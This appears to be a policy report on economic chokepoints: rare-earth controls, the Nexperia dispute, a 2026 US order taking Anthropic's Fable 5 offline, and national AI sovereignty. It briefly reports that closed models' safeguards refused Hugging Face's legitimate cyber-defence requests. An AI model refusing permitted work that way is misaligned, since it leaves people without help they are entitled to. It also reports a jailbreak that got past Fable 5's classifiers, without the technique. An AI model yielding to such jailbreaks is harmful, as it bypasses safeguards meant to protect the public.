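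The April licences stayed in force. 24 Kanal's *Торгова війна на паузі* cites customs data showing that China's rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were still about 20 percent below their 2022–2024 average. In early November 2026 the US Treasury secretary urged China to carry out its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". On 9 November both governments extended parts of the truce. China suspended its October controls until 10 January 2027, and the United States extended 178 tariff exclusions for Chinese goods.

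China has extended the suspension of its separate ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), though it still forbids exports to American military users. The day after China announced the extension, the United States said it planned a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

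### Nexperia, a company cut in two

Nexperia, a Netherlands-based company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened, saying it feared that Nexperia's technology, money and production could move abroad. A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under independent management.

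China answered by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in Dongguan. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from that plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. After talks, China let supplies resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. But The Standard's *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* reports that Wingtech did not get its voting rights back.

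Nexperia's Chinese units stopped taking instructions from headquarters in October 2025. Headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) and of opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. The Chinese units have begun to qualify local wafer suppliers. Wingtech says in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* that they also built their own business software system after their employees' computer accounts were blocked in March 2026.

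In November 2026 Nexperia's Dutch arm sued Wingtech. Wingtech rejects the claim, which it says is for $2 billion (The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*). The officials the Dutch court appointed are now looking for new investors. Wingtech says they have proposed dividing the company, but they deny planning to do so (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

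### When both sides can cut each other off

In the earlier bargaining example, Westland would forfeit $60 million in fees from Southland to avoid losing $100 million in concessions from other countries. Suppose Southland refines a metal that Westland needs, and withholding it would cost Westland $50 million. A cutoff would then cost Westland $110 million, so it should back down. Southland can prevent a cutoff even if it couldn't win an exchange of cutoffs, as long as Westland believes it would retaliate. That is plausible if withholding the metal would cost Southland much less than it could save by getting the cutoff lifted.

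The truce between Washington and Beijing fits this pattern, but only for new measures. Each side postponed its latest controls and kept many of its older ones. China still requires the licences it introduced in April, and Trump said after the Busan meeting that Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips would not be sold to China. Fear of retaliation seems to have stopped an escalation without reversing the earlier controls. But this evidence comes from only one pair of countries, and the deal also covered tariffs and soybeans, so rare earths can't fully explain the truce.

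In the Nexperia case, the prospect of Chinese retaliation did not at first deter the Dutch government, which may not have expected China to cut off chip supplies. China's retaliation then helped get the government's order suspended, but it could not reverse the court's decision. Retaliating against a government may not be enough when a court or a company has to make the concession that the retaliating state wants.

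Farrell and Newman wrote mostly about American power in 2019, but their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, describes other states using similar tools against the United States. They argue that China has been building the laws and agencies needed to exploit its supply chains, while Washington has been weakening its own. In rare earths, China had long met the first of their two conditions for using a hub, because the refineries were on its territory, and its licensing system now lets it meet the second.

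### Can users get around a hub?

Critics argue that hubs are easier to bypass than the theory implies. China cut its rare-earth export quotas sharply in 2010 and prices soared, but buyers redesigned their products to use less and found other suppliers. Prices eventually returned to normal. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes examined this episode in *Market structure and economic sanctions* (2021) and stressed how well the market adjusted.

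Yet 14 years after that shock, China still refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths. Buyers no longer faced the high prices, but they still depended on China. According to The Business Times, new mines are unprofitable as long as China keeps supplying, so investors have little reason to finish them. This supports Farrell and Newman's claim that hubs last, though it suggests that a single shortage does less harm than people fear when it begins.

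Finding new suppliers is also slow for ordinary goods. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* cites research showing that American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier in the 2018–19 trade conflict. When American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, other countries replaced roughly two-thirds of the lost imports, often at higher prices. Laptops from Southeast Asia, for example, cost 20 percent more on average. These averages cover goods with many producers, so a hub should take longer to replace.

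Another criticism is that the theory treats firms as if they just carry out orders. Micron found a legal way to resume shipments to Huawei, SWIFT disconnected banks that no European law required it to drop, and Nexperia's Chinese units began building their own supply chain. Farrell and Newman partly allow for this, since their second condition includes lobbies strong enough to block a policy. Their later book, *Underground Empire*, also gives more attention to business leaders, including Walter Wriston, who ran Citibank when its rivals built SWIFT. But a theory that starts from jurisdiction still can't predict well whether a firm will resist, comply or overcomply.

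Using cutoffs too often may also make them less effective. Jack Lew, then US Treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that excessive sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system. Farrell and Newman acknowledge this risk but doubt that states can leave the system quickly, and they subtitled a 2019 essay "Why It's Too Late to Decouple". The slow growth of Russian and Chinese payment networks supports their view so far. But Mint points out that once a company has paid to find another supplier, it may keep that supplier even after a truce.

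The Business Times calls a full rare-earth embargo a "one-shot weapon" for this reason, and argues that China gains more by maintaining the threat than by carrying it out. Licensing lets officials maintain it by slowing shipments enough to alarm buyers, then releasing them before a rival mine becomes profitable.

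## What happened when Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government imposed a licence requirement, covering only foreigners, on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so both models went offline worldwide within hours. Rare earth buyers had more time to adjust when China began requiring licences, because shipments slowed over weeks and some buyers had stocks to use up. The US government lifted its requirement after 18 days. Nobody has reported that Washington demanded anything from other states in return.

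### Limits the companies chose themselves

AI companies had been turning away some foreign customers for two years. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block their access to its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. OpenAI did not officially serve China, but many developers there had been using its models. Chinese AI companies quickly offered them cheap or free replacements.

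In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to any company majority-owned by firms based in China or another country it did not serve, wherever the company operated. The rule cut off a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent company, but not a Chinese citizen working for a French bank.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, much more strictly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 150 vetted companies and government organisations got access, according to AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. They were supposed to use the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems and browsers, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

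In all these cases the company chose its own customers, and it could check who owned a firm or vet 150 organisations one at a time. Checking the nationality of everyone who uses a product sold to the public is much harder.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit new models for 30 days of cybersecurity testing before release. The testing was voluntary, and the White House said it was not imposing mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece critical of what followed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before the government acted against his company.

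On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on public sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted partners.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on the evening of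 Friday 12 June. Anthropic disabled both models and left its older ones running.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few vetted partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The listed US organisations, with talks about adding others |

The exemption of 26 June came in a second letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It covered "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models. In his letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address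 security risks", to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for future releases.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The product customers got back was therefore slightly more restrictive than before.

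### How a chat became an export

The June letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually restricts a type of product by publishing a rule for everyone. With an "is informed" letter, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, effective immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

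The letter cited two legal powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, the rules under that Act, let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

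It is doubtful that either power covers ordinary use of a hosted model. When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the model's weights normally stay on a server in the United States, and only the answer leaves the country. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and cloud companies had relied on that advice. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. House members evidently thought that existing law did not already cover it.

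Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers two things the government might have been controlling, the models' weights and their dangerous answers. The law fits a control on the weights well, but such a control would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees, because customers never receive the weights. If the government was controlling dangerous answers, it could argue that instructions for a cyberattack count as "technology", which the regulations define broadly. But the order apparently covered every use of the models, including requests for recipes. Rozenshtein argues that the government could justify this only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest.

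The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models.

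Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the controls ended so soon, a ruling would matter mainly for any future order.

### Did the government order a shutdown?

On the evening of the cutoff, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order "to suspend all access" by foreign nationals. Mayer Brown describes a requirement to get a licence before giving them access. Both had the same effect on foreign customers that night, because Anthropic had no licence to serve them. But the government can relax a licence requirement for selected users, as Lutnick did two weeks later.

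Neither version required Anthropic to cut off Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But the company could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Checking passports would not have been enough either, since export law treats foreign citizens who are US permanent residents much like US citizens.

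Like Adobe in Venezuela, Anthropic withdrew more service than the law required. Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, suggests that shutting down access may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown gave American customers a reason to complain to their own government.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side in an account quoted by Rozenshtein. He said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

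Anthropic replied on 12 June that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the tests are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this capability from anyone, including Chinese hackers.

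Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Reddie agrees with Anthropic on the more general point that nobody can yet build a useful model that is impossible to jailbreak. A government that withdrew every model with a known jailbreak would soon have none left on the market.

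Independent writers disagree about how much was at stake. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that at least four other models had roughly similar capabilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two University of Surrey academics, takes the danger more seriously, citing Anthropic's own report that Mythos Preview had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. These views are compatible with Anthropic's defence, because a model can be dangerous without its safeguards even if a particular jailbreak gets past only a few of them.

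Barring foreigners is also an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. The order would make more sense if officials were worried about spies. Semafor reported that fears of access by a China-linked group prompted the order, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports*. Another reported trigger, according to AInauten's summary, was the South Korean phone company SK Telecom's access to Mythos. Neither report is confirmed.

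Hostility towards Anthropic may have played a part too. Earlier in 2026 the government had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But hostility towards Anthropic can't explain why the government also asked OpenAI later that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

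### Allies ask for guarantees

The order made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Read literally, the order also barred Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had spent the previous weeks helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

A few days after the shutdown, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in Évian, France. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, they discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, partly so that the partners could build better defences against cyberattacks.

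The EU then sought its own guarantee of access to American chips and models. This was the top request of Roberto Viola, its most senior digital policy official, when he went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. He came home without even an informal promise, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026). The EU did get an informal assurance that it would not have to copy American controls on chip exports, so Washington was apparently willing to limit its demands on allies but not its freedom to cut them off.

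Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, responded that the United States "holds a real ‘kill-switch’ over essential technologies" and was more than willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said that President Trump's repeated threats against countries such as Denmark had already destroyed trust.

On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent US diplomats a cable with talking points against this view. Reuters saw the cable, and its report appeared in The Straits Times as *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. Rubio told the diplomats that a narrow pause or a 30-day test before release was not a kill switch, and that the government had no "magic button". He also wanted them to argue against building rival AI systems, which he considered a waste of resources.

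As far as anyone knows, Rubio is right that no button exists. The government had to write to Anthropic, and Anthropic had to obey. But unlike his examples, the June order removed a product that customers were already using, and it covered every use. A customer in Copenhagen lost access within hours, about as quickly as if there had been a button.

The order also undercut Washington's own programme to promote American AI abroad, which offered faster export licences and help from American officials. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI.

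### Was it coercion?

The order was probably not coercion, at least of other states. To coerce a government, Washington would have had to tell it what to do to get the models back, and no such demand is publicly known. Reiners calls the order a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak and argues that the White House could pressure its allies in ways that hurt its own companies less. He also claims that American controls on frontier models have "only tightened" since the G7 summit. That seems inconsistent with their removal on 30 June, unless he means the informal limits on later releases.

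The government put pressure on Anthropic. By Sacks's account, it first asked the company to fix or withdraw Fable 5. It then imposed the controls, and lifted them once Anthropic had made commitments, much as ZTE got its supplies back by accepting American terms. Anthropic's concessions may have been smaller than they look, since the company says some of them continued work it was already doing with the government. If the controls were meant to pressure Anthropic, foreign customers were caught in a dispute between an American company and its own government.

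Most of those customers probably lost little. Suppose Fable 5 saves a Danish software company 1,000 hours of work a month, and Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that Anthropic left running, saves it 900. If the company has to switch to Opus 4.8, it loses 100 hours a month. A threat to repeat the cutoff wouldn't extract much from Denmark while the next-best model is nearly as good. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems may have lost more, if Anthropic is right that no other model does this as well.

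The European lawmakers may still be right that Washington has leverage. Before June, a dependent state could doubt that the US government had the legal means to cut off a model, or that it would give up an American company's sales to do so. Both now look more likely, which raises p, the probability that refusing a demand leads to a cutoff, in the compliance condition C < p × L.

But the order also gave allies less reason to comply, because they had lost Fable 5 without refusing any demand and might expect to be cut off again whatever they did. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that European partners feared becoming so reliant on American models that Washington could use them as an economic weapon. If that fear leads them to find substitutes, the loss from a cutoff, L, will fall too.

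### The prediction from 2019

Farrell and Newman had expected that the United States, lacking suitable institutions, would struggle to shut other states out of the internet. In June 2026, the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models with a single letter. This was easier because it had to write to only one company, which ran the models on computers it controlled. Excluding a country from the whole internet would take the cooperation of far more companies.

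Their rival explanation, that earlier administrations did not want to exclude anyone, now looks stronger. The Act that Lutnick relied on dates from 2018, a year before their article appeared. BIS still had its old advice on remote access on its website when it sent the letter, so the government changed its reading of the law without waiting for Congress to change the law. A court might still reject that reading, which would mean the institutions were weaker than they looked in June.

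Farrell and Newman were also partly right about capacity, because Washington could not exclude foreigners without excluding Americans too. Selective Availability in GPS had the same flaw. A government will hesitate to make frequent use of a measure that also harms its own citizens. The list of trusted partners made the order more selective, and if AI companies start verifying users' identities, a future order could spare Americans from the start.

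### Requests, lists and a rule about chips

After June the government controlled access to new models mainly through requests. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, describing this as a short-term step. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. In the same report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying the White House does not approve releases.

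Companies soon competed to become trusted partners and get models before the public did, though The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about the programme. Foreign governments may find an informal request harder to contest than an export control, because they have no regulation to challenge or licence to apply for.

No second order barring foreigners from a model has become public, though BIS can send an "is informed" letter without announcing it. In November BIS extended export controls to another kind of remote access, renting advanced chips. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop restricted users from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries.

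The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre abroad that supplies companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. For example, if a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company, its supplier needs a licence to send it any more.

The rule's legal basis, like that of the June letter, is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say it had no authority over the provision of computing power, and that the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also abolished a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced and the Trump administration had never enforced.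 Foreign customers cannot learn from the rule which models might need a licence next.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argued in November that Australia and the other members of Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, should get priority access to AI, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

The administration has put more emphasis on what allies should do to protect American technology. On 15 November, the day BIS announced its rule, officials from several Pax Silica countries, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The signatories agreed to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI from theft and hostile buyers.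 The BIS rule required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the Emirates, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight expected it to disrupt Israeli chip designers immediately unless they already had American approval.

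## How far can states reduce their dependence on foreign AI?

A country that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on American models may still need an American licence for the chips, as Singapore and the Emirates do under the November 2026 rule. No state outside the United States and China is close to training frontier models on its own. But many states could keep a weaker but still useful model running through a cutoff for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

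### Where a supplier can cut a country off

An AI service depends on several layers, and different companies and governments control them. The table gives the likely effects of losing one layer while keeping the others. The entries for a month and a year are rough estimates, since few countries have lost a layer for that long.

| Layer | Who controls it | After a day | After a month | After a year |
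|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and other US designers, factories in Taiwan | No change | Expansion stops | Broken chips go unreplaced, and new models run slowly |
| Data centres abroad | Their owners and the host state | Work there stops | Some work moves home | Depends on what the country has built |
| Cloud services | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Files and programs are out of reach | Urgent work moves elsewhere | Most work has moved, at high cost |
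| Open model weights | US, Chinese and French developers | No change to stored copies | Perhaps one missed release | The stored model is a year older |
| Access to a closed model | Mostly US companies | Requests fail | Users have switched to the next-best model | The loss grows if closed models pull ahead |
| Updates | Chip, software and model companies | No change | New security flaws stay open | New software stops working with the old |

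Losing chip supplies hurts a country slowly because it keeps the chips it has installed. Chinese AI companies, for example, had been renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. One of them, Zhipu, has postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

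Some American companies now sell cloud services designed to reassure foreign governments. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has a European board and staff and operates only in Europe. Froman, president of the American think tank Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that this may be the closest American allies come to digital sovereignty. Such a cloud could presumably run for a while after Washington ordered Amazon to stop supporting it, but it would still need Amazon's software updates.

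### Who has the computing power?

The United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects kept by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Froman gives the United States roughly 75 percent and China 15, though he suspects the Chinese figure is too low. Both sources probably rely on the same count from mid-2025, so they don't confirm each other. That count also assigns computing power by location, so an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts as Emirati. American control is therefore probably wider than the figures suggest.

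Governments have responded with "sovereign AI" projects, which CNAS defines as state-backed projects tied to national strategic interests and supported by substantial public money. By mid-2026 there were 184 of them in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), but the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounted for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed funding. That total includes both announced plans and actual spending.

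Most of these projects also rely on foreign companies. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, and probably to more, since some entries list no chip supplier. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, have an American one. But the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after CNAS first published the index in April.

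### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a closed model first reaches a score in January and an open-weight model matches it in May, the open-weight model is four months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, measures this lag on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days individual models took to match earlier closed ones. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports a US government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

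| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, in ORF Middle East | Spring | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, on single hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, on long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | November | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
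| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

These figures cover different models and tests, so it is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the lag on hacking had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months. Tom's Hardware warned in November that it could reach nine, partly because American companies were making distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, harder. Several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

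Open models may also lag further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that such tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Developers can prepare for a public test more easily than for a private one. The post also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which can make the lag look longer than it is.

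A short lag can still mean a large loss of ability if closed models have just improved sharply. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It scored 32 percent, while leading American models averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would lose less than the gap implies.

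Open models are sometimes more useful than closed ones. When Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, came under cyberattack in 2026, it asked closed models for help. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Zhipu's open model GLM, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

### Training a national model

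Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for countries that start with little AI capability. They expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and some of its cost figures come from consultancy websites. But the conclusion would hold even if the true costs were much lower, because outside the top ten spenders, a country's disclosed sovereign AI investment rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars in total, according to CNAS.

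South Korea has one of the more ambitious projects. A group led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters in about 73 days, using at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than five times as many. Britain's main public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster needs roughly 130 to 180.

However, matching an old model quickly gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months, and that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a frontier run cost $100 million today and both trends held, three years from now a country could match that model for about $4 million, but a run at the new frontier would cost about $4 billion.

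An older or smaller model can be enough for a particular job. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. It is much less capable than the most advanced models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted version does this better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

### Running somebody else's model at home

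It is much cheaper to download an open-weight model and run it on domestic computers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for a government and its essential services costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language adds a few million. The country also needs people who can test and operate the models, which costs tens of millions a year.

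The largest models need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, so it takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store them. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 chips. A set that size would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices for a large cluster. A government with many thousands of users would need many such sets.

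India has concentrated on using AI widely rather than on matching the most advanced models. It has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, and the government supports models such as Sarvam, which works in Indian languages and is already used in health and education. India is also one of the few countries with working programmes for computing, models and data, but it still imports its chips.

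Open-weight models are good enough for most business tasks, according to ORF Middle East, and RedMonk thinks they reached that level by July 2026. Many governments haven't worked out which of their tasks need a more capable model, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment. In cyber defence, for example, sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first usually don't require a frontier model, but finding unknown flaws may.

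Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep the weights on their own storage, because a download site can close as easily as a model provider. They also want governments to test regularly whether essential services can switch to the stored model. A stored copy doesn't improve, though. If a country saved a model that was four months behind the frontier and got no newer release, the copy would be about sixteen months behind a year later, assuming the frontier kept moving at the same pace.

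### Several suppliers and shared computers

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight fallback. Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of cutting off Southland in a given year. If the risks are independent, Southland has a 1 percent chance of losing both. If both suppliers are American and the main danger is a government order covering both, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Buying one model through two cloud companies doesn't help either. In June 2026 Fable 5 disappeared from all the major clouds at once, because the order applied to Anthropic.

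A Chinese company would be a more independent second supplier, but Beijing could then watch Southland and cut off its service, just as Southland fears Washington could. The US government follows similar advice. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed American national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers.

Countries can also share the cost of computers. The EU wants to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single data centre owned by the American company SpaceXAI. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Sharing saves the most when members need the computers at different times, but a cutoff like the one in June would hit them all on the same day.

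Stanford FSI describes a more ambitious approach, in which middle powers build a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. They would have to agree on standards and buy technology jointly. Washington could undermine the effort by offering individual members better terms.

The United Arab Emirates has tried to become too valuable to cut off. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has an agreement with Washington for an AI campus that could draw five gigawatts. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Oracle, an American company, operates Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud, which uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The UAE has also published its own open-weight models, Falcon, which it could keep running on its existing chips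 after a cutoff.

### The hedges depend on foreigners too

National data centres shift a country's dependence from American clouds to American chips. Installed chips can keep running for a while under an embargo, but the country still needs replacement chips and software updates. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China being wholly free of American technology in the near term.

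States that build on open-weight models depend on companies continuing to publish them. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Meta has since kept its Muse Spark model closed. The strongest open models now come almost entirely from China, and their terms are getting stricter. @IT reports that Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest new Qwen model while leaving a small version free. Developers in general are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons.

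The Chinese government could also stop future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The US government already has some influence over these releases through its chip controls, since Zhipu can't publish models it lacks the computers to train.

The US government has also considered restricting the use of Chinese models. In late July 2026, days after the release of Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and raised the possibility of sanctions or a ban on American companies using their models. Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week.

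Southland could still run Kimi K3 on its own machines under a ban on American companies, but the ban could stop it from downloading the model from an American website or renting an American cloud to run it. Sanctions on Moonshot could go further if banks and chip suppliers became afraid to deal with its users, as they did with Iran's customers. ORF Middle East expects countries that adopt Chinese models widely to face the sort of American pressure they faced over Huawei's equipment.

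### Are sovereign AI projects a waste of money?

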